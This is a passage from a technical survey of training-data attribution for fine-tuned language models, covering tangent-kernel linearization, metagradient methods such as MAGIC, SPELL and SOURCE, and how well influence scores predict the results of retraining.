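*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) investigates why a model with a hundred million parameters or more can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. It extends the kernel theory to the optimizer Adam and tests it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved as the theory predicts when a prompt turned the task into predicting a masked word. For a film review, such a prompt might add "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible".

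A likely reason is that the pretrained model already assigns higher probability to sensible words in the blank, so fine-tuning starts close to a solution. This isn't true of a new classification layer with random weights. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also stress that the prompt has to be meaningful, and note that some fine-tuning runs in Malladi and colleagues' own results did not follow the linearization.

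*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) builds an attribution method on this work by replacing fine-tuning with a kernel regression that uses the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. It justifies the replacement by citing earlier findings that this kind of regression performs about as well as fine-tuning. But similar accuracy is weak evidence that the regression's attributions hold for the fine-tuned network, because two classifiers can both be right on 90% of the test questions and still depend on different training examples.

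OLMo's preference training is a harder case than the ones Malladi and colleagues studied. It used hundreds of thousands of pairs instead of a few dozen examples, and it almost completely reversed the model's response to the reformatted request. Training could still have been lazy, but the amount of data and the size of the change give no reason to expect it.

### A bound for fine-tuning with a penalty

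Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to guarantee lazy training instead of hoping for it. They add a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights θ₀, so that fine-tuning minimizes

$$\|f_\theta(X)-Y\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where X is the training inputs, Y their targets and λ the strength of the penalty. They then prove a limit on the gap between the network's outputs and those of the tangent model after training for a time t, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps:

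$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2A^2E\left(\frac{4BE}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

E is the distance between the pretrained model's outputs and the targets. The constant A limits how fast the outputs can change as the parameters move, and the constant B limits how fast the gradients can change. If B is zero, the network is exactly linear. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent in very small steps, and values of A and B that hold within some radius r of the pretrained weights. A penalty of at least 2AE/r keeps the parameters within that radius for the whole run.

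As the penalty goes to zero, the bound approaches 4A²BE²t², which grows with the square of the training time and is zero for a linear network. As the penalty becomes very strong, the bound approaches 2A²Et, which does not depend on B and does not go to zero. When A, B, E and t all equal 1, the bound falls from 4 without a penalty to 2 with an infinitely strong one.

In this second limit, the strong penalty holds the network at its pretrained weights, where the linearization is exact. A gap remains because, in the proof, the tangent model is trained without the penalty. The size of the gap is how far the tangent model moves during training.

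Comparing the network with its expansion at the same parameters is more useful for attribution. The paper also proves that the penalized network's weights stay within 2AE/λ of the pretrained weights. By Taylor's theorem, the expansion's error is then at most 2A²BE²/λ², a bound that does approach zero as the penalty grows. With A, B and E equal to 1 and λ = 10, the bound is 0.02.

A developer would have trouble putting real numbers into either formula. In an appendix, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimate a smoothness constant for copies of the initial model with randomly shifted parameters. But they measure how fast the outputs change with the input, while the theorem requires how fast they change with the parameters. The bound also covers outputs on the training examples, and a developer's query is usually not one of them. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't cover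 fine-tuning without the penalty, which is how developers usually fine-tune.

Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). They trained with cross-entropy and a version of Adam, so the theorem's assumptions did not strictly hold.

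| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

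A penalty of 10 brought the network closer to its tangent model with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap between the two did not always shrink when the weights moved less. On SST-2, the unpenalized model moved furthest from the pretrained weights, yet its gap was smaller than with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. The distance a model moves is therefore not a reliable measure of how nonlinear the change was.

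The gaps were also large. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they agree. For SST-2 without a penalty it was 0.54, about what results when the network gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and the tangent model gives it 0.55. Even at the strongest penalty, the divergence was 0.32. The tangent model approximated the network's outputs poorly here, even though LoRA on a pretrained model is supposed to be an easy case for linearization.

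### Measured errors in larger models

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) studies attribution to groups of examples. It reports much smaller first-order approximation errors for four language models on SST-2 and on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it.

| Model | Error on SST-2 | Error on coin flips |
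|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

The errors in this table show that the output of these large models is nearly linear in the prompt embedding, the vectors that represent the prompt's text inside the model, over the distance between two similar prompts. They don't show whether the output is nearly linear in the weights, or how it responds to fine-tuning. The paper presents the errors next to the usual expansion in the weights, but its description of the method gives a different expansion for tasks of this kind, where the models learn from demonstrations in the prompt and those demonstrations are the training data to be attributed. Zhang and colleagues expand the output in the prompt embedding and estimate how it changes when one set of demonstrations replaces another,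 with the weights held fixed.

For other tasks, the expansion is in the weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. The first-order error averaged only 2.4% of the output, but attribution scores were still low. They divided the training data into 25 groups, retrained on random subsets of the groups and computed the LDS. Influence functions scored 0.03 and TRAK 0.14. Their own method, which refits the tangent model for each subset and then fits a nonlinear function to the results, scored 0.30.

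Linearization may not explain the whole failure. A model that adds up one effect per group reached only 0.18, so interactions between groups probably contributed. Still, the result shows that an error of a few percent of the output does not guarantee useful scores. In the same paper, influence functions correlated at 0.97 with actual leave-one-out effects for a logistic regression on breast cancer data, which is its own tangent model.

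### Attention and practical widths

The strongest claim against the lazy regime in transformers comes from *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026). Minoza and colleagues argue that a network with attention, which lets each token draw on the others in the text, would have to be impossibly wide to train lazily. They conclude that TRAK and EK-FAC scores lack a theoretical basis for such networks.

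The architecture they studied is a long way from a language model. Take the training set as a matrix X with one image per row, and compute

$$X X^{\top} X$$

Minoza and colleagues replace each image with a sum of all the training images, weighted by their similarity to it. They then scale each sum to length 1 and train an ordinary two-layer network on the results. Their "attention" therefore mixes training examples with one another before training begins, and it has no trainable parameters. In a language model, attention mixes the tokens within one text, and its weights change during training. The experiments used the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks up to 4,096 units wide.

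The theoretical argument depends on the condition number of the data, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The attention step cubes this ratio. To keep the kernel at initialization close to its infinite-width limit, the theorem requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the original ratio. For MNIST, the ratio is about 1,200 and its sixth power is about 3 × 10¹⁸. The number of training images raises the required width above 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, the required width is above 10²⁹.

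The proof, as the paper outlines it, gives an upper bound on how far the finite kernel can be from the infinite one. This bound shows that these widths are large enough, but smaller widths might also work. Ruling them out would require a lower bound.

A network can stay close to its own tangent model without approaching the infinite-width kernel. For example, the one-parameter model with α = 100 trains lazily even though its width is one. Attribution methods use the network's gradients at its actual width, as Minoza and colleagues do when they compute influence scores.

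Their measurements are mixed too. On CIFAR-10, as width increased from 16 to 4,096, the distance between the trained network and the infinite-width prediction rose from 3.7 to 12.6 with the attention step and fell from 246.2 to 56.9 without it. The network with attention was still closer to the prediction at all three widths in the paper's table. When they tried the softmax attention that transformers use, again across the training set, every image ended up pointing in the same direction, which made the comparison meaningless.

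They also altered the most influential training images slightly and recomputed the scores. On MNIST, 28.9% of these scores changed sign with the attention step and 3.3% without it. This raises the worry that someone could manipulate the scores deliberately. Since they didn't retrain any models for comparison, the result doesn't show whether the scores with or without attention better predict the effect of removing training images. The paper gives a reason to doubt that results about wide networks carry over to attention, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning a transformer is lazy.

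### The symmetry test

A fixed kernel makes a prediction that one can check without computing a single gradient. If a developer takes one small step of gradient descent on example A with learning rate η, the loss on example B changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(A)^{\top}\nabla L(B)$$

Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so training on A should lower the loss on B exactly as much as training on B lowers the loss on A. The effects have to be compared by loss because they can differ in log-odds. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to A a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer to B a probability of 0.9, with a tangent kernel of 1 between them and a learning rate of 0.01. A step on either example lowers the loss on the other by 0.0005. But the step on A raises the log-odds of B by 0.005, while the step on B raises those of A by only 0.001, because the model already gives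 the correct answer to B a high probability and has less to learn from it.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, carried out the test by training a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing, then fine-tuning separate copies on single handwritten digits and recording how each copy's loss on the other digits changed. The influence was roughly symmetric, even between noisy and clean digits, where they would have preferred asymmetry.

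They repeated the experiment with Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, using short statements about invented things, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". They describe the influences as generally asymmetric, but elsewhere they write that fine-tuning tends towards symmetry. In every set of statements, fine-tuning was more symmetric than putting the same statement in the prompt. The language model evidently departs from the prediction, but the paper doesn't make clear how far.

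Neither result is much evidence about lazy training. The formula comes from a first-order expansion at one point, and any smooth network satisfies it if the step is small enough. A kernel that changes completely over 10,000 steps can still be symmetric at each of them. Training longer on a single example doesn't help, because the total effect then also depends on the size of each example's own gradient, so even a fixed kernel gives asymmetric results.

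A failed test is also hard to interpret. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's size, so every parameter moves by about the same amount. This breaks the symmetry even in an exactly linear model. A test based on removing examples would have a similar problem, because the effect of removing an example is divided by 1 − leverage, which differs for A and B. The symmetry test works best as a quick check that a step of plain gradient descent was small enough for the first-order formula.

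### Comparing the error with the effect of a removal

Most of the errors reported so far measure how well a linearization reproduces a model's outputs. But a developer wants to predict the difference between the outputs of two models, one trained with the suspect data and one without, and this difference may be far smaller than either output.

Suppose the loss on a harmful answer is 2.000 after training on all the data and the tangent model predicts 1.980. An error of 0.020, or 1%, is harmless for predicting the loss. Now suppose that removing one example would raise the actual loss to 2.001. Whether the tangent model predicts this increase of 0.001 depends on its error for the retrained model:

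| Error, all data | Error, example removed | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.020 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| 0.020 | 0.022 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| 0.020 | −0.020 | +0.041 | +0.001 |

Suppose the true effect is 0.001 and the tangent model's error is about 0.02 on each training run. If the two errors are equal, they cancel and the predicted effect is exact. If they differ by a twentieth, the predicted effect can fall to zero, and if they differ by a tenth, it can have the wrong sign. Predicting the effect to within 10% requires the errors to agree to within 0.0001, or half a percent of their size.

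Runs that start from the same checkpoint and see the remaining data in the same order end close together, so the tangent model's errors on them should be mostly the same. In the one-parameter model, the tangent model at the start was wrong about the query by 0.328, nearly eight times the removal effect of 0.042, but it was wrong about the effect by only 0.012. The error in the predicted difference between two nearby endpoints depends on how much the gradients have changed since the point of expansion. Neither the large gaps that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured nor a small output error such as Zhang and colleagues' 2.4% therefore proves whether the tangent model would be useful for attribution.

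Most attribution methods expand around the final parameters, where the tangent model matches the network exactly, so the first error in the table is zero. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance to the retrained model, while the effect grows in proportion to that distance. If a removal has an effect of 0.001 with an error of 0.00001, the prediction is off by 1%. A removal that moves the parameters 100 times as far in the same direction has a predicted effect of 0.1 and an error of about 0.1. An expansion that is accurate enough for removing one preference pair can therefore fail for removing 30,000, even without counting interactions between the removed examples.

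A developer can measure the tangent model's error directly on a model small enough to fine-tune twice. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same data order, but one should leave out a group of examples. The developer can then compare the change in the query between the two runs with the change the tangent model predicted.

If the second run uses a new data order, training randomness makes the two runs' errors less likely to be similar. If the errors were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.028, or 28 times an effect of 0.001. Averaging over 100 pairs of runs would reduce this to 0.0028, still almost three times the effect. Reducing it to 0.0001, a tenth of the effect, would take about 80,000 pairs.

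## Linearizing the data weights instead of the model

The tangent model makes a network linear in its parameters. It is also possible to leave the network as it is and treat only the outcome of training as linear in the data weights. Write $F(w)$ for the query measured after training with data weights $w$. Near the full dataset, where every weight is 1,

$$F(w)\;\approx\;F(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i (w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}(\mathbf 1)$$

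The predicted effect of setting a group's weights to 0 is therefore minus the sum of the group's derivatives.

TRAK and EK-FAC make both simplifications by replacing the network with its tangent model at the end of training and then adding up first-order effects of the data weights. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, makes only the second simplification. It computes the exact influence function by differentiating through the whole training run without approximating any step.

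Linearizing the data weights doesn't require lazy training. The derivative of $F$ accounts for every change in the network's gradients during training, so it is correct whether the tangent kernel stayed fixed or doubled. The prediction is accurate if $F$ is close to linear between the full dataset and the reduced one. In the one-parameter model of the previous section, whose kernel doubled during training, the derivative with respect to the removed example's weight predicts a change of −0.0416, and the actual change is −0.0423.

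### Differentiating through the training run

A training run is a chain of steps. Let $s_t$ be the state before step $t$, which consists of the parameters and whatever running averages the optimizer keeps. Each step computes the next state from the current one and the data weights, $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. MAGIC goes through this chain backwards. With $q$ for the query as a function of the final state $s_T$, it starts from $\Delta_T=\nabla q(s_T)$ and computes for each step, from the last to the first,

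$$\beta_t=\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\!\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \Delta_t=\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top}\!\Delta_{t+1}$$

The vector $\Delta_t$ measures how strongly the final query depends on the state before step $t$. The vector $\beta_t$ has one entry per training example, which is the part of that example's influence that passes through step $t$. Summing $\beta_t$ over all steps gives the exact influence function. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$, the entry for example $i$ in the batch is $-\eta_t\,\nabla L_i(\theta_t)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$, and $\Delta_t=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at step $t$.

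A two-step example shows how this differs from the formula at the final parameters. A model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and its loss on an example with target $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. It takes one step on example A, with target 1, and then one on example B, with target 3, both with a learning rate of 0.5. The parameter goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.75. The query is the final value of θ, so the backward pass starts with Δ = 1. Step 2 moves θ by 1.25, which is B's influence. Step 2 also halves the effect of any earlier change to θ, so Δ drops to 0.5. Step 1 moves θ by 0.5, so A's influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

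| Removed | Actual change in θ | Derivative through the run | Formula at the final parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.375 |
| B | −1.25 | −1.25 | −0.625 |
| A and B | −1.75 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

The formula at the final parameters gives the wrong sign for A because it assumes that training has converged, in which case θ would be 2 with both examples and 3 without A. The tangent model doesn't cause this error, since the model is already linear in its parameter. The error in the last row remains even with exact derivatives. Step 2 partly undid step 1, and the size of that correction depends on B's weight, so the two effects aren't quite additive.

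Computing the derivative this way used to take too much memory, because the backward pass needs the states in reverse order. Bae and colleagues knew of no exact computation on a network with more than 300,000 parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solved the problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. It computes metagradients, which are derivatives of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training, such as the data weights. REPLAY saves only some of the states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest, which works if the run is deterministic. For 1,024 steps, it can work with about 64 stored states and three runs of training.

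In practice, a metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. At the one hour per run assumed earlier, MAGIC would score all the OLMo preference pairs for one query in three to five hours, while leave-one-out retraining would take decades. MAGIC is useful for finding which pairs to remove. A developer who already has a particular set in mind is better off retraining without those pairs, which takes one run and needs no approximation.

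### Retraining tests of MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and predicted its loss on 50 test images. In each trial, they removed a different random 1% of the training images and retrained with the same initialization and data order. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best baseline. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google, with LoRA on about 270,000 instruction examples and predicted its losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MAGIC reached 0.97, and the baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than chance.

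MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to show them on the same plot.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with more retraining and different queries, though the replication is not fully independent because Ilyas co-wrote the paper. They retrained 300 models for each removal level and predicted the results for 500 queries. For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. They also fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, starting every run from the same pretrained checkpoint. For this model, the LDS was above 0.99 at both levels. A likely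 reason is that a short fine-tuning run changes the network less than training from scratch, so the outcome is closer to linear in the data weights.

TRAK, EK-FAC and MAGIC all predict the effect of a removal by adding up one score per example. If the outcome of training were far from linear in the data weights, MAGIC would have failed in this test along with the others. For small random removals, then, much of the error in TRAK and EK-FAC must come from how they estimate the derivatives. They use a tangent model at one point, an approximate curvature matrix and the assumption that training converged. Some of the error also arises because they estimate an average over training runs, while the test measured the effect on one particular run.

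MAGIC's scores are also specific to that one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests these scores and keeps its comparison consistent by resuming training from a stored optimizer state with the data in the same order. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applied MAGIC to a fine-tuning set of 72 documents and used several data orders because scores from a single order can be noisy.

None of this tests removing all the harmful pairs, which is what a safety team would want to do. Random 1% removals, like the random halves discussed earlier, differ only slightly in how many harmful pairs they take out. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20% of it, because the straight line departs further from $F$ the further one follows it. Removing a concentrated group can also make predictions less accurate, even when the group is a small share of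 the data.

### Smoothness in the data weights

An exact derivative is a poor predictor if it changes abruptly when the data weights change slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth in the data weights, so that a small change in these weights changes the derivative only a little. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect on the query. Many standard training routines don't meet this requirement.

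The first step of the Adam optimizer is a simple case, because it depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose example A contributes 0.001 to the gradient of some parameter and the rest of the batch contributes −0.0009. The table shows how the first step, in multiples of the learning rate, depends on A's weight. In the last column, Adam divides by the square root of the squared gradient plus 10⁻⁶.

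| Weight of A | Gradient | Step with ordinary Adam | Step with 10⁻⁶ under the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0001 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | +0.00005 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 0.85 | −0.00005 | +1 | +0.05 |
| 0 | −0.0009 | +1 | +0.67 |

With ordinary Adam, the exact derivative at weight 1 is practically zero, so it predicts that removing A will have no effect, but the step actually changes by 2, from −1 to +1. With the added constant, the derivative predicts a change of 0.99 and the step changes by 0.77, so the prediction is inaccurate but has the right sign and roughly the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom added such a constant to Adam when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, mainly to keep the metagradients from blowing up.

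Entire networks can fail in the same way. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that an important cause was the position of batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations by their mean and spread within the batch. Placing this layer before each nonlinearity instead of after it made training smoother, as did widening the network and scaling down its final output. In the MAGIC experiments on CIFAR-10, the scaling factor was 0.04.

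Widening a network also makes training lazier, but according to Chizat and colleagues' theory, scaling the output down makes it less lazy. A training run can therefore be smooth in the data weights without being lazy, and vice versa.

A developer can check smoothness with three training runs and no metagradients. Engstrom and colleagues trained once on the original data, once with a small random change to it, and once with the same change doubled. For each parameter, they compared the shift between the first two runs with the shift between the last two. Their measure, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of parameters that moved in the same direction both times minus the share that reversed, with more weight on parameters that moved further. They changed the pixels of 1,000 training images, so their measurements don't directly cover changes in data weights, but the same check works for those.

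The smoothest versions of the ResNet-9 were almost as accurate as the best ones. The larger drawback for a safety investigation is that the developer has usually already trained the model, using a routine not designed to be smooth. Repeating the preference training with a modified optimizer gives a slightly different model, so the developer would first have to check that it also complies with harmful requests when the formatting instruction is present. Otherwise, the scores would explain a behaviour that the new model doesn't have.

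Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy for models trained from scratch. Running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the attributed part of the run was enough to make the rest smooth. The scores then leave out any influence the data had during those first steps.

### Sharing the computation between queries

MAGIC requires a separate backward pass through training for each query, so 500 queries take 1,500 to 2,500 times the computation of one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC take longer than MAGIC for a single query, but extra queries add little time with those two methods.

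The developer of OLMo may not need a separate backward pass for each query. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can start from the sum of many query gradients and return the sum of their influences. If the query is the average loss on compliant answers to Goodfire's 120 harmful prompts, computing the scores takes one pass instead of 120. These scores won't show which pairs affect which prompt, but the developer may not need that to choose which pairs to remove.

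Chen and colleagues use the same fact when they need separate scores. They arrange the influences in a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example. Each backward pass measures one weighted combination of the rows. They then approximate every row by the closest vector they can build from the measured combinations. This requires one extra pass forwards through training for each backward pass. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, differ in how they choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the matrix as a whole, so queries with large influences count most. SPELL scales the rows to similar lengths because the LDS weights every query equally.

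The table gives SPELL's LDS for 500 queries. With 500 backward passes there is nothing left to approximate, so the last column is MAGIC.

| Model | Data removed | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, from scratch | 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9, from scratch | 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 92M language model, fine-tuned | 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| 92M language model, fine-tuned | 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

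SPELL beat the other practical methods at these budgets, but with 100 backward passes, a fifth as many as MAGIC, it lost about half of MAGIC's accuracy. Those 100 passes still take as much computation as several hundred training runs. A good approximation of the matrix also doesn't guarantee good predictions. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's relative error on the matrix was only 0.16, yet its LDS was 0.34. A minority of queries have much larger influences than the rest, and MAGE can recover those influences well while missing most of the others.

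### Predicting removals before the query is known

A safety team may want to prepare for later questions, such as what caused a behaviour that users discover after release. MAGIC can't run its backward pass in advance because the pass starts from the query. A forward pass through training instead starts from one chosen change in the data weights. It computes how the final parameters respond to that change, and the result can be used for any number of queries. But each new change needs another pass, and if the change is a single removal, the pass takes at least as much computation as retraining.

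The method in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) trains many copies of the model, each with the data weights perturbed in a random direction, so the removal doesn't have to be chosen in advance. For each copy, the method records how the parameters depend on the size of the perturbation, including the quadratic and higher terms. It can later use these records to estimate the effect of any small removal on any query. The quadratic and higher terms capture interactions between the removed examples, which a sum of scores for individual examples leaves out.

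Gunn proves that enough copies make the error as small as desired, if the higher terms of the expansion shrink quickly. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the target error. With the proof's constants, reducing the error to a tenth of the paper's stability bound with 99% probability takes about 82,000 copies. That figure is for the worst case, and Gunn's experiment used 500 copies.

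That experiment shows that a linear prediction can fail even for a small removal when the removed examples are concentrated on one feature. Gunn trained microgpt, a minimal language model, for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. The experiment removed all 18 names that contain the letter "x" and measured the effect on the loss for the name "max". Those names account for less than 2% of the steps, about the same share as in the random removals that MAGIC predicted well. The exact linear prediction was still not accurate enough, but adding quadratic and cubic terms corrected it. The model is far too small to show how large the problem would be in a real language model. But the case resembles the developer's, since the removed names all teach the same feature and the query depends on it. A rough training routine is an unlikely explanation, because Gunn had made the training smoother with a larger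 constant inside Adam's square root and a smooth activation function.

### Approximating the training run

Other methods follow the path of training but simplify it. SOURCE (Bae et al.) divides the training run into a few segments and assumes the average gradients and curvature stay the same within each. It needs only a few saved checkpoints, and Bae and colleagues used six in their experiments.

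Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and a direction with curvature $\sigma$. The classical influence function multiplies an example's gradient in this direction by $1/\sigma$. SOURCE multiplies it by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this factor is 0.1 for a curvature of 10, the same as $1/\sigma$. For a curvature of 0.001, it is about 10, whereas $1/\sigma$ is 1,000. In this flat direction, 100 steps are far too few to reach the minimum, so SOURCE limits the influence. A damped influence function with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, gives nearly the same factors, so SOURCE with a single segment is close to an ordinary influence function whose damping is set by the learning rate and the number of steps. Damping can therefore be interpreted in terms of retraining, as the effect of a training run of limited length.

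With several segments, SOURCE can also account for forgetting, because each later segment multiplies an earlier effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. For the same learning rate and number of steps, this keeps 90% of the effect in a direction with curvature 0.01 and almost none in a direction with curvature 1. SOURCE can therefore estimate how much a pretraining document still matters after fine-tuning, while a single formula at the final parameters cannot separate the stages. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC, which it uses for the curvature. Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Their largest model had 120 million parameters.

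The segments can also limit how far back one differentiates. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses segments this way to make metagradients practical for larger models. It then uses the metagradients to choose better data weights. This requires less accuracy than predicting the effect of a particular removal, because a weight only has to move in a helpful direction.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors such methods make by simplifying the training run. They left single examples out of single training steps, continued training, and compared the actual change in the loss with the predicted change. The largest avoidable error came from assuming plain gradient descent, as existing methods do, when developers usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam. The table shows the rank correlation between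 predicted and actual effects before and after they corrected this.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even with the right optimizer, accuracy fell as the learning rate rose. In smaller networks that classified handwritten digits, it also fell as more steps separated the omitted example from the end of training. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the first-order expansion, whose error accumulates from step to step. They also derived a way to estimate this error without retraining. On the digit classifiers, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so a developer could use a similar estimate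 to flag unreliable scores.

Their explanation seems to conflict with MAGIC's near-perfect results, since MAGIC is also a first-order method. Differences between the tests could account for this. Deng and colleagues removed single examples from single steps, where the effects are tiny, and MAGIC's training runs had been adjusted for smoothness. The efficient method that Deng and colleagues started from also replaces the Hessian at each step with a sum of gradient products, so part of the remaining error may come from approximating the derivative rather than from the linear approximation itself. They did not test MAGIC, which would have separated these two sources of error.

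## Which retraining question an influence score answers

An influence score can support a forecast only if it estimates the effect of the same retraining the developer has in mind, which was the third premise. The developer has to choose a starting point, whether to consider one particular run or the average over many, and how long to train. The new run could last as long as the original or continue until training converges.

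The answers can be far apart even for a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose gradient descent moves θ from 0 towards 10, the mean of ten targets, and the developer stops it at 6. One example has a target of 1, and the other nine targets have a mean of 11.

| What the developer does without the example | Result | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trains from 0 for the same number of steps | 6.6 | +0.6 |
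| Continues from 6 until training converges | 11 | +5 |
| Continues until convergence twice, with and without the example, and compares | 11 and 10 | +1 |
| Computes the influence function at θ = 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

Four fifths of the +5 comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the example.

The starting point matters even when every run converges, if the model has more parameters than the data can determine. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Example A requires a + b = 2, and example B requires a = 0, so training on both gives a = 0 and b = 2. Without B, gradient descent from the start raises both parameters equally and ends at a = 1 and b = 1. If training instead continues from a = 0 and b = 2 without B, nothing changes, because those values already fit A. The influence function also predicts no change, because the gradient of the loss on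 B is zero once the model fits B.

Goodfire retrained OLMo from scratch for the preference stage. Continuing to train the released model without the suspect pairs would be a different experiment, because that model has already learned to comply with the harmful requests and the remaining pairs may do nothing to reverse this.

### Five parts of the mismatch

In the early 2020s, influence functions had a poor reputation in deep learning. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, pointed out that one of the few successes on a deep network, Koh and Liang's, used a network with only 2,600 parameters. In their own tests, the scores often disagreed with retraining. How badly they disagreed depended on the network's width and depth, the weight decay, the method of inverting the curvature matrix and the choice of query.

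*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines why influence scores disagree with leave-one-out retraining. It starts from leave-one-out retraining and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the score the software computes.

1. **Warm-start gap.** Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original initialization.
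2. **Proximity gap.** The loss gains a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which has the same effect as damping.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** A penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data replaces the training loss, so the model no longer improves just by training longer.
4. **Linearization error.** The tangent model replaces the network, and a quadratic function of the outputs replaces the loss.
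5. **Solver error.** An iterative algorithm approximates the product with the inverse curvature matrix.

Bae, Ng and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because they are differences between questions, and call the other two "errors" because they are inaccuracies in the answer. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Outputs differ from model to model, so sizes can be compared only within a row.

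| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
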